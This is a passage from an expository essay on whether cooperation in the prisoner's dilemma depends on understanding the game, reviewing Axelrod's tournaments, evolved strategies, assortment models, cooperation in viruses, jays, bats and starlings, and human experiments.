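Hofstadter concluded that cooperation does not require "reflective rationality". To play tit for tat, a player only has to recognise its partner and remember the partner's last move, and he thought even bacteria could do this. His argument is convincing about the player, but it leaves open whether a programmer has to understand the game, because people had written every program in the tournaments.

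### Later checks

Tit for tat's two victories made it famous as a general strategy for handling conflict. Rapoport and colleagues argue that these wins depended on how Axelrod set up the contest. They used the scores from the first tournament to recalculate the winner under a different format. In this format, the programs play in three groups of five, and the three group winners then play each other. The groups can be drawn in 756,756 ways, and tit for tat won 11% of the resulting tournaments, behind two other programs that won 30% and 25%.

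They also ranked the programs by how many opponents each outscored, and tit for tat came last. It can never outscore an opponent, because it never defects more often than its opponent.

I find the change of format more informative than the change of scoring. A program that always defects can never be outscored by its opponent, so counting wins rewards the behaviour that leads to mutual defection. Someone who only wants points has no reason to care whether the other player gets more. With the new format, the eight nice programs still won 99.7% of the tournaments. The case for not defecting first therefore still holds, at least in a field like Axelrod's, although the case for tit for tat in particular is weak.

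The second tournament has held up better. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs to run on modern computers and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the repeats. A program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod might well have announced a different winner. Borufsen's program plays much like tit for tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent seems to be random or hostile.

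Tit for tat did less well against other sets of strategies. In a tournament of 272 programs, which combined the original entries with 209 newer ones, the best of the originals was Borufsen's, in 16th place. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit for tat never won.

Eleven of the top sixteen programs in the tournament of 272 came from computer searches. People wrote the search procedure, and a computer tried large numbers of candidate strategies, keeping and varying the ones that scored best. Knight and colleagues report that these strategies cooperate a great deal with one another and seem to exploit weaker opponents. The strategies don't always follow Axelrod's advice. He warned against envy, for example, but being a little envious fits them better.

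These strategies show that a search can produce better play than programmers' own ideas about how to play. But the strategies were trained against opponents designed mostly by people, so some human understanding may have shaped them through those opponents.

### Breeding rules from random strings

Axelrod (1987) had already tried something similar in *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding.

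Each rule in his simulation based its move on the last three rounds. A round can end in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible three-round histories, and a rule had one letter, C or D, for each. Six more letters stood for imaginary moves before the match began, which provided a history for the first round. There are about 10²¹ possible strings of 70 such letters.

Each run of the simulation began with twenty random strings, which played matches of 151 rounds against eight programs chosen to represent the second tournament. Strings with higher scores had more offspring. Two parents produced two offspring by swapping parts, and an occasional mutation changed a letter at random. After fifty generations, a run had tried at most a thousand strings.

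In most of the forty runs, the population ended up with rules that played like tit for tat and scored about as well. They kept cooperating with a partner who cooperated, retaliated when the partner defected without provocation, and resumed cooperating once the partner did. Overall, 95% of the evolved rules' choices were the same ones tit for tat would have made.

In eleven runs, the typical rule did substantially better than tit for tat. These rules defected in the first round, and sometimes in the second, and used the other player's reaction to tell what kind of player it was. They then exploited the one program among their eight opponents that let them, and settled into mutual cooperation with most of the others. No entrant to the tournament had managed to write such a program. Axelrod doubted that these rules would do well elsewhere, since they had adapted to eight particular opponents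 in fixed proportions. If the opponents could evolve too, the exploited program would become rare.

People wrote those eight opponents, many with reciprocity in mind, so the simulation rewarded rules that fit human ideas about good play. This weakens the experiment as evidence that cooperation can arise without anyone understanding the game.

Axelrod also did ten runs without the eight programs, in which the twenty evolving rules played only each other. Cooperation fell at first, because few random rules respond to what their partner does, and defecting scores higher against an unresponsive partner. After ten or twenty generations, some rules began to reciprocate cooperation. They did well with each other and didn't lose much to defectors, so they spread, and the average score rose again.

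I think these ten runs are the best evidence here that players can escape mutual defection in a repeated game without anyone designing a strategy for it. Axelrod understood reciprocity very well, but he didn't put it into the rules or their opponents. In *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hourigan and Eck also got cooperation from a random start, with a different representation of strategies. But niceness was unstable in their simulation unless there was selective pressure to maintain it.

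The evolved rules cooperate because defection brings retaliation. Causal decision theorists also accept this reason for cooperating, so none of this counts as theory-based cooperation.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Tit for tat does poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose two players use it and one defects by accident. The other retaliates in the next round while the first goes back to cooperating, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may restore cooperation or may lead to mutual defection. If mistakes are rare and the match is long enough, the players spend equal time in all four outcomes and average 2.25 points, which is what they would get by choosing each move with a coin toss.

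Another simple rule, "win-stay, lose-shift", does better. A player repeats their last move if it earned 5 or 3, and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. If two players use this rule and one defects by accident, that player receives 5 and defects again, while the other receives 0 and switches to defection. Both then receive 1, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the mistake.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, simulated mutation and selection in populations of strategies that chose their moves with various probabilities. They reported that win-stay, lose-shift, which they also call Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. It corrects mistakes and also exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects against one by accident, it gets 5 points and so keeps defecting.

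The second advantage protects cooperation, though it sounds unattractive. Suppose everyone in a population plays tit for tat and each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. Each player averages 30 points per match. An unconditional cooperator who joins them also averages 30, so selection doesn't remove such players, and their numbers can grow by chance. A constant defector averages 14 against tit for tat and 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 4/9 of the population, the defector averages more than 30 and defection spreads. In a population that plays win-stay, lose-shift, the other players start exploiting unconditional cooperators as soon as someone makes a mistake, so unconditional cooperators stay rare.

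Win-stay, lose-shift also has a weakness. Against a constant defector, it keeps switching back to cooperation and averages 0.5 a round, while the defector alternates between 5 and 1 and averages 3. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift also average 3 each when neither makes a mistake, so with these payoffs the rule has no advantage over constant defection in a population where almost everyone uses it. A variant that sometimes keeps defecting after mutual defection would give the defector less.

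In one respect the rule requires even less understanding than tit for tat, because a player using it doesn't have to notice that there is another player. It has to remember only its own last move and whether the result was good.

Established cooperation can break down, although Hofstadter, following Axelrod, wrote that it is permanent. Axelrod had shown that defectors can't directly invade a population of reciprocators, but they can invade after unconditional cooperators have spread, as in the example above. Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen argue in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018) that some sequence of mutants can undermine any equilibrium if there is no limit on which strategies can appear. Populations then move back and forth between more and less cooperative states. Cooperation can therefore evolve without any understanding of it, but it can also disappear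 again.

### One-shot games and assortment

Reciprocators also need to meet one another to get started. With the same 0.9 chance of another round, two constant defectors get 10 points each from a match. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors gets 9 and dies out. If a few tit-for-tat players arrive together and play a fraction *m* of their matches with each other, for 30 points each, they average 30*m* + 9(1 − *m*) per match. This is more than 10 when *m* is above 1/21, or just under 5%.

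This is an example of assortment, the tendency of players of one type to meet their own type more often than they would by chance. A small amount of assortment can start cooperation in a repeated game. In a one-shot game, cooperation depends entirely on assortment because nobody can retaliate.

Suppose that every player is born either a cooperator or a defector, and that players with higher payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their type. A player meets its own type with probability *r* and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a share *x* are cooperators. Players might meet their own type more often than chance because relatives live near each other, for example.

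A cooperator's partner cooperates with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, so cooperators average 3*r* + 3(1 − *r*)*x*. A defector can only meet a cooperator through a random meeting, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*x*, so defectors average 1 + 4(1 − *r*)*x*. Subtracting one from the other, cooperators out-earn defectors when

3*r* − 1 − *x*(1 − *r*) > 0.

The condition is harder to meet when there are more cooperators about, because a defector then has more of them to exploit. This leads to three kinds of outcome:

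| Chance of meeting one's own type (*r*) | What happens to the cooperators |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | They die out |
| 0.4 | They settle at 1/3 of the population |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | They settle at 1/2 |
| 0.45 | They settle at about 0.64 |
| Above 1/2 | They take over, whatever share they start with |

When half the population cooperates, the condition is that *r* is more than 3/7. A player's partner then makes the same choice as the player with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/2, which is 5/7 when *r* is 3/7. Evidential decision theory also starts to recommend cooperation when this probability passes 5/7.

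The agreement holds for every *r* and *x*, not only at the halfway point. The general evidential condition for cooperating, given earlier, is that 3*a* + 4*b* is more than 5, where *a* and *b* are the chances that the other player matches your cooperation and your defection. In this population, *a* is *r* + (1 − *r*)*x* and *b* is *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*). Substituting these into the evidential condition gives the condition for cooperators to out-earn defectors.

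The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the general point in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), whose title refers to Richard Jeffrey's classic statement of evidential decision theory, *The Logic of Decision*. Evolutionary game theorists usually assumed that players meet at random, in which case a dominated strategy such as cooperation dies out. Skyrms dropped that assumption, so to calculate a type's average payoff he had to weight its payoffs by the chance of each kind of partner *given that type*, which is Jeffrey's formula. With enough correlation, a dominated strategy can take over. If every player always meets its own type, selection favours the type that does best against itself.

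A causal theorist can accept all this. The first defector to appear in a group of cooperators gets a payoff of 5 while the cooperators get 3, as the dominance argument implies. But its descendants inherit its defection and tend to meet each other, and when they do, they get 1. Selection depends on how cooperators do on average compared with defectors, which is the comparison evidential theorists favour. This explains why cooperators can multiply, but it doesn't establish which comparison a person should use when making a single choice.

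### Partly Kantian preferences

The players in that example have fixed behaviour. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull instead studied which preferences evolve when players choose what they like best but only their material payoffs affect how many offspring they have. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), they found that when players can't see each other's preferences, selection under assortment favours people who are partly selfish and partly Kantian. These people put weight *k* on the payoff they would get if the other player did the same as them, and the rest on their actual payoff. The stable value of *k* equals the degree of assortment, so when players meet at random, *k* is 0 and selection favours ordinary selfishness.

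In the prisoner's dilemma, the Kantian part of such a person compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, a difference of 2. The selfish part sees a loss from cooperating of 1 + *y*, where *y* is the chance that the other player cooperates. The person therefore prefers cooperation when 2*k* is more than (1 − *k*)(1 + *y*), which rearranges to

3*k* − 1 − *y*(1 − *k*) > 0.

This is the assortment condition with *k* in place of *r* and *y* in place of *x*. Someone whose *k* matches the assortment in their population will prefer to cooperate exactly when cooperators do better on average. They don't need to know anything about assortment or Kant's ethics.

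Kantians would still fail the tests that separate theory-based cooperation from other kinds. Suppose *k* is 0.6 and a Kantian learns that the other player has already defected. With *y* at 0, the left side of the condition is 0.8, so the Kantian cooperates anyway and gets 0. An evidential or functional decision theorist would defect. The Kantian's taste for cooperation comes from a past link between players, and it stays the same when that link is missing.

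The inborn cooperators of the simpler example have the same limitation. When assortment falls, each one keeps cooperating, and the population adjusts only because cooperators become rarer. These models show that one-shot cooperation can survive without anyone understanding it. But this cooperation isn't robust, because any defector the cooperators meet can exploit them.

### What the modeller decides

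The builder of such a model chooses the payoffs, who meets whom, and which strategies can appear, and each choice can determine the result. In the assortment example, setting *r* to 0 guarantees that defection wins. The example also leaves out the strategy of cooperating only with one's own type, so selection couldn't have produced it. Likewise, Axelrod's seventy-letter strings could never evolve into a rule that looks back four rounds.

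The payoffs matter as much. Rapoport and colleagues point to a prisoner's dilemma, once used in experiments with people, in which a lone defector gains 50, a lone cooperator loses 50, two cooperators gain 1 each and two defectors lose 1 each. By the formulas given earlier, cooperating is a good reply to the Grim strategy in this game only if the chance of another round is at least 49/51, or about 96%, compared with 50% for the usual payoffs. If the game is played only once, the other player would have to match your choice about 98% of the time, instead of 71%, for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff.

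One might argue that cooperation still depends on someone understanding the theory, because modellers use that understanding when they make these choices. That seems right for Skyrms, who knew what correlation would do before he added it. It is less convincing for Axelrod's ten runs, because a programmer could have set up an ordinary payoff table, repeated meetings and a short memory without any idea of what would evolve. The equivalent for one-shot games would be a population in which assortment strong enough to support cooperation arises without a modeller setting its level.

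## Cooperation in microbes and animals

A virus cannot represent a payoff, let alone decision theory, and nobody programmed it. If viruses, bats and birds avoid mutual defection, they do so without anyone understanding the game. But the payoffs in nature are not specified in advance, so it is often hard to tell whether living things are in a prisoner's dilemma.

### A virus that evolved into mutual defection

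The biologists Paul Turner and Lin Chao found a prisoner's dilemma in phi6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several of these viruses enter the same cell, they draw on a common pool of the products their genes make. In game theory, a virus that adds a lot to the pool is a cooperator, and one that adds less but takes a larger share is a defector.

*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* describes an experiment in which Turner and Chao bred six populations of the virus for 250 generations. In three crowded populations, they mixed five viruses with every bacterium, and in three sparse ones, they mixed one virus with every 500 bacteria. If viruses land on cells at random, about 97% of infected cells in a crowded population receive more than one virus, compared with about 0.1% in a sparse population. A virus in a sparse population therefore almost always shares its cell only with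 its own descendants.

The crowded populations became fitter at first and then less fit, which was puzzling because natural selection is supposed to improve fitness. To find out why, Turner and Chao made a virus from a crowded population compete with its ancestor in mixtures where it initially made up 10% to 90% of the total. The evolved virus outgrew the ancestor in every mixture, but its advantage was smaller when it was more common.

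Turner and Chao calculated the payoffs from this trend, setting the fitness of ancestors among themselves at 1. An evolved virus so rare that it meets only ancestors has a fitness of 1.99. When the evolved virus is so common that both types meet only evolved viruses, it does 1.28 times as well as the ancestor. To split that ratio into two payoffs, Turner and Chao infected cells with one type or the other, never both. The evolved virus then did 0.83 times as well as the ancestor, so its fitness among its own kind is 0.83. Dividing 0.83 by 1.28 gives 0.65, the fitness of an ancestor surrounded by evolved viruses.

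| | Shares a cell with ancestors | Shares a cell with evolved viruses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ancestor (cooperates)** | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| **Evolved virus (defects)** | 1.99 | 0.83 |

The viruses face a prisoner's dilemma because defection dominates cooperation, yet a population of defectors is 17% less fit than its ancestors. Selection still led them to mutual defection.

The earlier formula for players who are alike also applies here if we treat each infection as a game between two viruses. Cooperation does better on average only if the two viruses in a cell match at least about 89% of the time. The sparse populations easily met that condition, while the crowded ones mixed unrelated viruses.

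Cheating does not always create a prisoner's dilemma. Some viruses lose most of the genes for making proteins and survive by using what complete viruses produce. A population of only these cheats can't reproduce, so mutual defection leaves no offspring, which is worse than being a lone cooperator. Each type then does better when it is rare, so selection preserves a mixture.

In their follow-up, *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao bred the ancestral virus under strictly clonal conditions, in which viruses shared cells only with their own copies. When they made the resulting cooperators compete with selfish viruses, the payoffs had changed, and they predicted that the two types would coexist. Coexistence requires a cooperator surrounded by defectors to do better than another defector would, so the game was no longer a prisoner's dilemma. The change came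 from a new lineage bred under different conditions, not from further evolution of the defectors.

The crowded populations may not have stayed in a prisoner's dilemma either. According to *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, the cheaters' disadvantage was especially clear after 200 generations, but by generation 300, viruses from crowded and sparse populations were equally fit in both conditions.

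### Blue jays that had to wait for their food

Turner and Chao measured viruses' payoffs in offspring. Researchers usually can't do this with animals, but they can set an animal's payoffs in food. In *Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stephens, McLinn and Stevens (2002) put pairs of unrelated blue jays in adjoining compartments, where a bird cooperated by hopping to one perch and defected by hopping to another. A bird earned 4 pellets if both cooperated, 2 if both defected, 6 if it defected alone and 0 if it cooperated alone. With these payoffs, cooperating with a tit-for-tat player is worthwhile if the next round counts for at least half as much as the current one, the same threshold as with the usual payoffs.

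Jays had defected in earlier experiments, and the researchers suspected that impatience was the cause. Studies of how animals choose between small immediate rewards and larger delayed ones suggested that a one-second delay can halve the value of food. If each further round halved the value again, a jay would be exactly at the threshold for cooperation, however many rounds were left.

In each of the eight pairs, only one bird could choose freely. The other was a "stooge", and a computer controlled its moves by lighting up one perch. The stooge either played tit for tat or always defected. The researchers also varied when the birds could eat. In some treatments the birds got their pellets after every round, while in others the pellets collected in a transparent box that opened after every fourth round. Each free bird went through all four combinations. Each time, it began with payoffs that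 encouraged it to cooperate and then made a thousand choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

When the stooge always defected, the jays nearly stopped cooperating, whether or not the food accumulated. When it played tit for tat, cooperation stayed high if the food accumulated, but if the food came after every round, three of the eight birds kept cooperating and the other five drifted towards defection.

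The jays did not play tit for tat themselves. After cooperating with a stooge that defected, they cooperated again about half the time. They were most likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation and least likely after mutual defection.

The free bird faced a prisoner's dilemma, at least as measured in pellets, and kinship can't explain its behaviour. But the stooge had no choice to make and received two pellets per round whatever happened. The experiment shows that a jay can learn to cooperate with a reliable reciprocator, which is easier than getting two free birds to cooperate with each other. Stevens and Stephens (2004) note that jays in a 1995 experiment did not cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but readily cooperated when there was no temptation to cheat. Bautista and Martín found no cooperation among coal tits even in a weak form of the game.

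To cooperate, the jays needed a box that brought the consequences of several choices together. A better understanding of the game would not have helped them, because they cared very little about food they would get a few seconds later.

### Vampire bats that feed each other

A vampire bat can starve after two or three nights without blood, and about 8% of adults fail to feed on any given night, according to Denault and McFarlane (1995), in *Reciprocal Altruism Between Male Vampire Bats, Desmodus Rotundus*. Bats that have fed sometimes regurgitate blood for hungry ones. In *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat*, Wilkinson (1984) concluded that this sharing depended equally on relatedness and opportunity for repayment. The behavior became a textbook example of reciprocity in animals.

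Kinship accounts for most of the food sharing Wilkinson saw in the wild. Mothers feeding their pups made up 70% of the 110 cases. A parent and its offspring share half their genes by descent, so selection can favour feeding a pup that never repays, as long as the meal benefits the pup more than twice as much as giving it up harms the mother. Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, report that of the 21 other cases where the relationship was known, 16 involved close relatives and only one involved unrelated bats.

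The evidence for reciprocity comes mainly from captivity. Wilkinson starved one bat at a time and returned it to a group that had eaten. On six occasions, an unrelated bat that the hungry bat had previously fed had the chance to feed it in return, and on four of them it did. That was more than chance would predict, but the sample is small.

*Food sharing in vampire bats* (Carter and Wilkinson, 2013) describes a larger experiment, which recorded 204 feedings over two years. How much one bat gave another depended on how much it received from that bat, and kinship made no detectable difference once the researchers took this into account. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if bats ignored kinship.

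The bats did not strictly take turns. A hungry bat got blood from four others on average, and the amount it received from a partner was only weakly related to what it had last given that partner. Giving and receiving were more clearly balanced over longer periods.

Two bats could also end up giving each other similar amounts of help if each fed bats that resembled it. Neither would then be responding to what the other had done. This would be an animal version of cooperating with a player because they are like you.

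*Development of New Food-Sharing Relationships in Vampire Bats* (Carter, Farine and colleagues, 2020) found that resemblance is probably not enough to make vampire bats feed each other. The researchers caught 27 females at two distant sites in Panama and introduced bats from one site to bats from the other. If resemblance were enough, strangers should have fed each other straight away, and most often in large groups, where a bat has more companions that might resemble it. Among strangers that did form a feeding relationship, the first donation came after an average of 18 days in pairs and groups of four, but after 232 days in a large group where they also had familiar partners.

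Among vampire bats that began as strangers, grooming usually came before feeding. A bat groomed a stranger more and more in the period before that stranger first fed it, which suggests that bats test a relationship with small favours before risking larger ones. In 13 pairs of former strangers, both bats fed each other, compared with the 4.6 pairs expected by chance. The first meeting seems to matter less (*Long-term cooperative relationships among vampire bats are not strongly predicted by their initial interactions*).

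These exchanges form a prisoner's dilemma if a bat would do better by accepting blood and never giving any, as long as the others didn't react. This is plausible because a donor gives up energy it could use, but nobody has measured how giving blood affects the number of offspring a bat has. By 2020, nobody had shown that a bat gives less to a partner that stops repaying either. Carter and colleagues wanted an experiment that prevented one bat in a pair from returning food, to see whether the other would stop feeding it.

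### Starlings that swap roles

Superb starlings in Kenya help to raise one another's chicks. A study led by Alexis Earl, then in Dustin Rubenstein's laboratory at Columbia University, used records of hundreds of birds over 40 breeding seasons between 2002 and 2021, and DNA samples to identify relatives. Shea (2025) reports in *New Study Shows That Birds Form Bonds That Look a Lot Like Friendship* that the birds favoured relatives but also repeatedly helped particular unrelated birds, even when they could have helped relatives.

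All About Birds' *In Africa, Nesting Superb Starlings Get Help From Family Friends* describes how two unrelated birds may exchange roles over several years, with one breeding while the other brings food to its chicks. Kinship is therefore unlikely to explain these pairs, and a helper may wait a year or more to be helped in return. That delay is far longer than the one most of the blue jays failed to handle, so starlings may have evolved a tendency to form such partnerships without weighing future rewards.

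Shea's article describes the starlings as expecting their help to be returned. Records of who fed whose chicks can't show that they do. A bird could help a familiar companion without expecting anything, and selection could still favour the habit because companions tend to return the help.

It is also unclear whether the starlings are in a prisoner's dilemma. If extra chicks make the group larger and safer, a helper gains even if nobody ever repays it. Biologists call this benefit group augmentation, and according to Cosmos' *It takes a village*, the researchers think it operates alongside reciprocity. If the benefit is large enough, a bird has no incentive to refuse to help. Finding out would require comparing the lifetime breeding success of birds that return help with that of birds that only accept it.

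### Are animals really playing this game?

The zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock concluded in 2009 that there was little firm evidence of reciprocity in animal societies. He thought many apparent exchanges were probably mutualism, where helping benefits both animals anyway, or manipulation, where one animal gets another to help it. *Game theory in biology* describes the issue as unsettled but notes that biologists increasingly consider these alternatives.

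The pied flycatcher, a small bird, joins its neighbours in harassing predators. Field experiments have supported reciprocity between neighbours. But a bird that joins an existing mob faces less risk than the one that started it, and a larger mob is more likely to drive the predator away, so joining may benefit the bird immediately.

Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary took a position between the two sides in 2011. They agreed that animals rarely keep exact accounts as a tit-for-tat player does, perhaps because natural situations rarely meet all the assumptions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But they thought that in most of the cases they reviewed, an animal could gain by cheating. If so, something must limit cheating, even if it isn't tit for tat.

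Carter (2014), in *The Reciprocity Controversy*, replies that reciprocity seems rare because researchers have narrowed its definition. Some require an animal to understand the payoffs, keep score and plan ahead. Carter thinks an animal can instead reciprocate using a specialised ability that works only in natural conditions, like the memory of birds that hide food in thousands of places. On this view, the blue jay experiments were a poor test because they removed the natural and social cues that might trigger such an ability.

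Carter's definition requires only that an organism adjust the help it gives to the help it gets, and Norway rats appear to meet it. *Norway rats recruit cooperation partners based on previous receipt of help* describes an experiment in which 19 rats could work with a partner that had cooperated before or one that had not. It finds that rats choose partners based on past help, regardless of kinship.

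Some of the clearest evidence comes from organisms without brains. Plants supply food to bacteria and fungi that live on their roots and provide nutrients in return. When experimenters prevented some of these partners from giving anything back, the plants supplied them with less. Plant and partner belong to different species, so kinship can't explain the exchange. However, a plant immediately saves resources by supplying less to a useless partner, so it may not be resisting any temptation. The partner could gain by taking food and giving nothing, but the plant's response removes that gain.

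Carter's definition is better for deciding whether cooperation requires understanding, because a definition that requires planning settles the answer in advance. Under Carter's definition, an exchange is still a prisoner's dilemma only if it has the payoffs of one. Phi6 is the only case here in which researchers measured all four payoffs in terms of the organism's own fitness.

None of these organisms shows robust, theory-based cooperation. Jays, bats and rats respond to how a partner has treated them, like the reciprocators in Axelrod's simulations. The ancestral phi6 keeps cooperating when a defector enters the cell, like the inborn cooperators in the assortment example. A bat that feeds its relatives is more selective, but a relative can still take the blood and give nothing back.

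Cooperation can evolve without any understanding on the part of the player or a designer, and so can mutual defection. In Turner and Chao's experiments, the descendants of a single virus evolved into cooperators or defectors depending on how often more than one virus infected the same cell.

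## Laboratory experiments with people

People who have never studied decision theory often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even when they play a stranger only once. When the same two people play each other repeatedly, their cooperation follows the incentives fairly well. Cooperation in a one-shot game is harder to explain, and some people who cooperate may have misunderstood the game.

### The first hundred rounds

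In 1950, Flood and Dresher recruited two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, to play 100 rounds. The payoffs favoured Williams, but each man earned half a cent more from a round of mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. According to *Θεωρία παιγνίων. Το δίλημμα του αιχμαλώτου* (Ηλιόπουλος, 2023), neither knew about John Nash's work on equilibria. Alchian cooperated in 68 rounds and Williams in 78, so at least 46 rounds must have ended in mutual cooperation.

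Williams was the first to try cooperating, and Alchian was slow to reciprocate, according to a story by Barkley Rosser that Econlib (2013) reprinted. Their cooperation broke down just before the end. Both men wrote comments as they played, which William Poundstone reproduces in his book *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Alchian began by assuming that Williams would defect, and was confused when he didn't. Williams thought cooperation was clearly best for both of them and punished Alchian's defections to teach him this. Later, Alchian was annoyed that Williams was earning more and wouldn't share.

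Williams was using rewards and punishments, much as a tit-for-tat player does. He didn't need to think that he and Alchian would choose alike.

Nash, who was visiting RAND, objected that the experiment didn't test his theory for the one-shot game, because the players could react to each other and so were playing one long game rather than a hundred short ones. He was right, but even in the long game, backward induction leads to defection in all one hundred rounds, because both players knew which round was the last. Flood and Dresher had hoped that someone would resolve the dilemma with a better theory, but "the solution never came", according to Poundstone, who is quoted in Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*.

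### How often people cooperate once

In 1995, David Sally reviewed 37 studies and found that people cooperated 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 5% to 97%. *Cooperative Behavior in the Ultimatum Game and Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses his average as a benchmark for one-shot games and cites the British game show *Golden Balls*, where 574 contestants cooperated 53% of the time. The show's game penalizes cooperation slightly less than a true prisoner's dilemma does, because a contestant whose opponent tries to steal the prize gets nothing whether they cooperate or steal.

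Suppose that 47% of players cooperate and that they meet at random. With the usual payoffs, cooperators average 1.41 and defectors average 2.88. The overall average is about 2.19, much higher than under mutual defection. But this cooperation, though common, is not robust, because cooperators meet someone who exploits them more than half the time.

Cooperation rates vary considerably with the payoffs, even though a player who defects because defection is dominant should do so whatever the exact payoffs are. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants and separated the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to defect against a cooperator. In the usual table, the risk is the 1 point you lose by cooperating with a defector, and the temptation is the 2 points you gain by defecting against a cooperator. Risk best explained the differences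 in cooperation between one-shot games, while temptation best explained those between repeated games of known length. Women cooperated more than the average man when the risk was low, and less when it was high.

On the LSE blog, Mengel concludes that when people fail to cooperate, it is usually because they worry about being exploited, not because they are greedy. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020) found nearly the opposite in an experiment that varied risk and temptation separately in one-shot games. Temptation had the largest effect, and risk had no significant effect. Temptation mattered partly because it made people expect less cooperation from their opponents. Such an experiment isolates causes better than a comparison of studies that differ in many other ways, but it covers a narrower range of games. I wouldn't treat either result as settled.

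People who reason about similarity would also respond to the payoffs. The threshold for how often the other player must match you is 5/7 (about 71%) with the usual payoffs. It rises to 75% if either the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 6 or the lone cooperator's falls from 0 to −1. A player who used a single matching probability would therefore give equal weight to a point of temptation and a point of risk. Neither Mengel's result nor the later experiment closely fits this pattern, although a player who thought cooperation and defection were matched at different rates could weigh the two unequally.

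### When people meet again

Experimenters can give a repeated game an uncertain end by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the players continue. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared such games with games of fixed length. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour, and its effect closely followed theoretical predictions.

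In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when the chance of another round was too low to make cooperation an equilibrium, people cooperated less as they played more games, until few cooperated at all. Their later survey of many such experiments found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this isn't enough for most people to cooperate. They explain that cooperation rates are high only when cooperating remains worthwhile despite real doubt about what the other player will do. With the usual payoffs, this requires a chance of another round of at least 3/5, compared with the 1/2 needed for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

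*The shadow of the future promotes cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Blake, Rand and colleagues, 2015) reports that adults in these experiments mostly play something like tit for tat or always defect. To find out whether children do the same, the researchers tested 64 pupils in an American school, with an average age of 11.6. Each child saw a tray on a laptop screen. Pushing the tray gave three coins to the other player, and pulling it gave one coin to the child. If both children pushed, they got three coins each, and if both pulled, they got one each. If only one pulled, that child got four coins and the other got none. The children could later exchange their coins for prizes.

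Some classes played six-round games with one anonymous partner at a time, while others got a new partner after every round. The odds of a child cooperating were about 1.8 times as high with the same partner as with changing partners over all rounds, and 3.4 times as high in the first round, before anyone could respond to a partner's behaviour. The children must therefore have seen some difference between the two kinds of game in advance.

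The children also adjusted to what their partners did. A child who had just cooperated did so again 53% of the time if the partner had cooperated too, but only 11% of the time if the partner had defected. After a child defected, the partner's last move made little difference. Boys tended to keep defecting once cooperation had failed, as in the Grim strategy, while girls were more willing to try cooperating again. However, there were only 20 boys, and the researchers assigned the conditions to five whole classrooms, so differences between classrooms could account for part of the results. Even so, the children's ability to reciprocate doesn't seem to depend on formal training in game theory.

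### When everyone knows the last round

The children knew that each game would last six rounds, so backward induction implies defecting in every round. But they cooperated about as often in the last round as in the fifth.

Adults respond to the approaching end of a repeated game, but most don't defect from the start. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the payoffs and the number of rounds affect how much people cooperate at the beginning, though backward induction implies that neither should matter. With practice, people settle into cooperating until some late round, as long as the other player does too, and then defecting. As they play more games, the first defection comes earlier.

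So people learn something like backward induction by experience, one round at a time, and they earn less money as they do. With the usual payoffs, two players who cooperate for the first eight rounds of a ten-round game and then defect earn 26 points each. If they learn to defect two rounds sooner, they earn 22 each.

Cooperating for most of a game with a known end can be sensible for a selfish player. In *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can explain such cooperation. A simplified example shows how slight uncertainty can be enough.

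Suppose *n* rounds remain and you think there is a chance *q* that the other player uses tit for tat, and that otherwise they always defect. You could defect throughout, which earns *n* + 4 against tit for tat and *n* against a defector. Or you could cooperate once to find out which kind of player you have. If they defect, you defect from then on and earn *n* − 1. If they cooperate, you keep cooperating until the last round and defect there, which earns 3*n* + 2. Compared with defecting throughout, this loses 1 point against a defector and gains 2*n* − 2 against tit for tat, so it is worthwhile when *q* is more than 1/(2*n* − 1).

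| Rounds left | How likely tit for tat must be |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0.5% |

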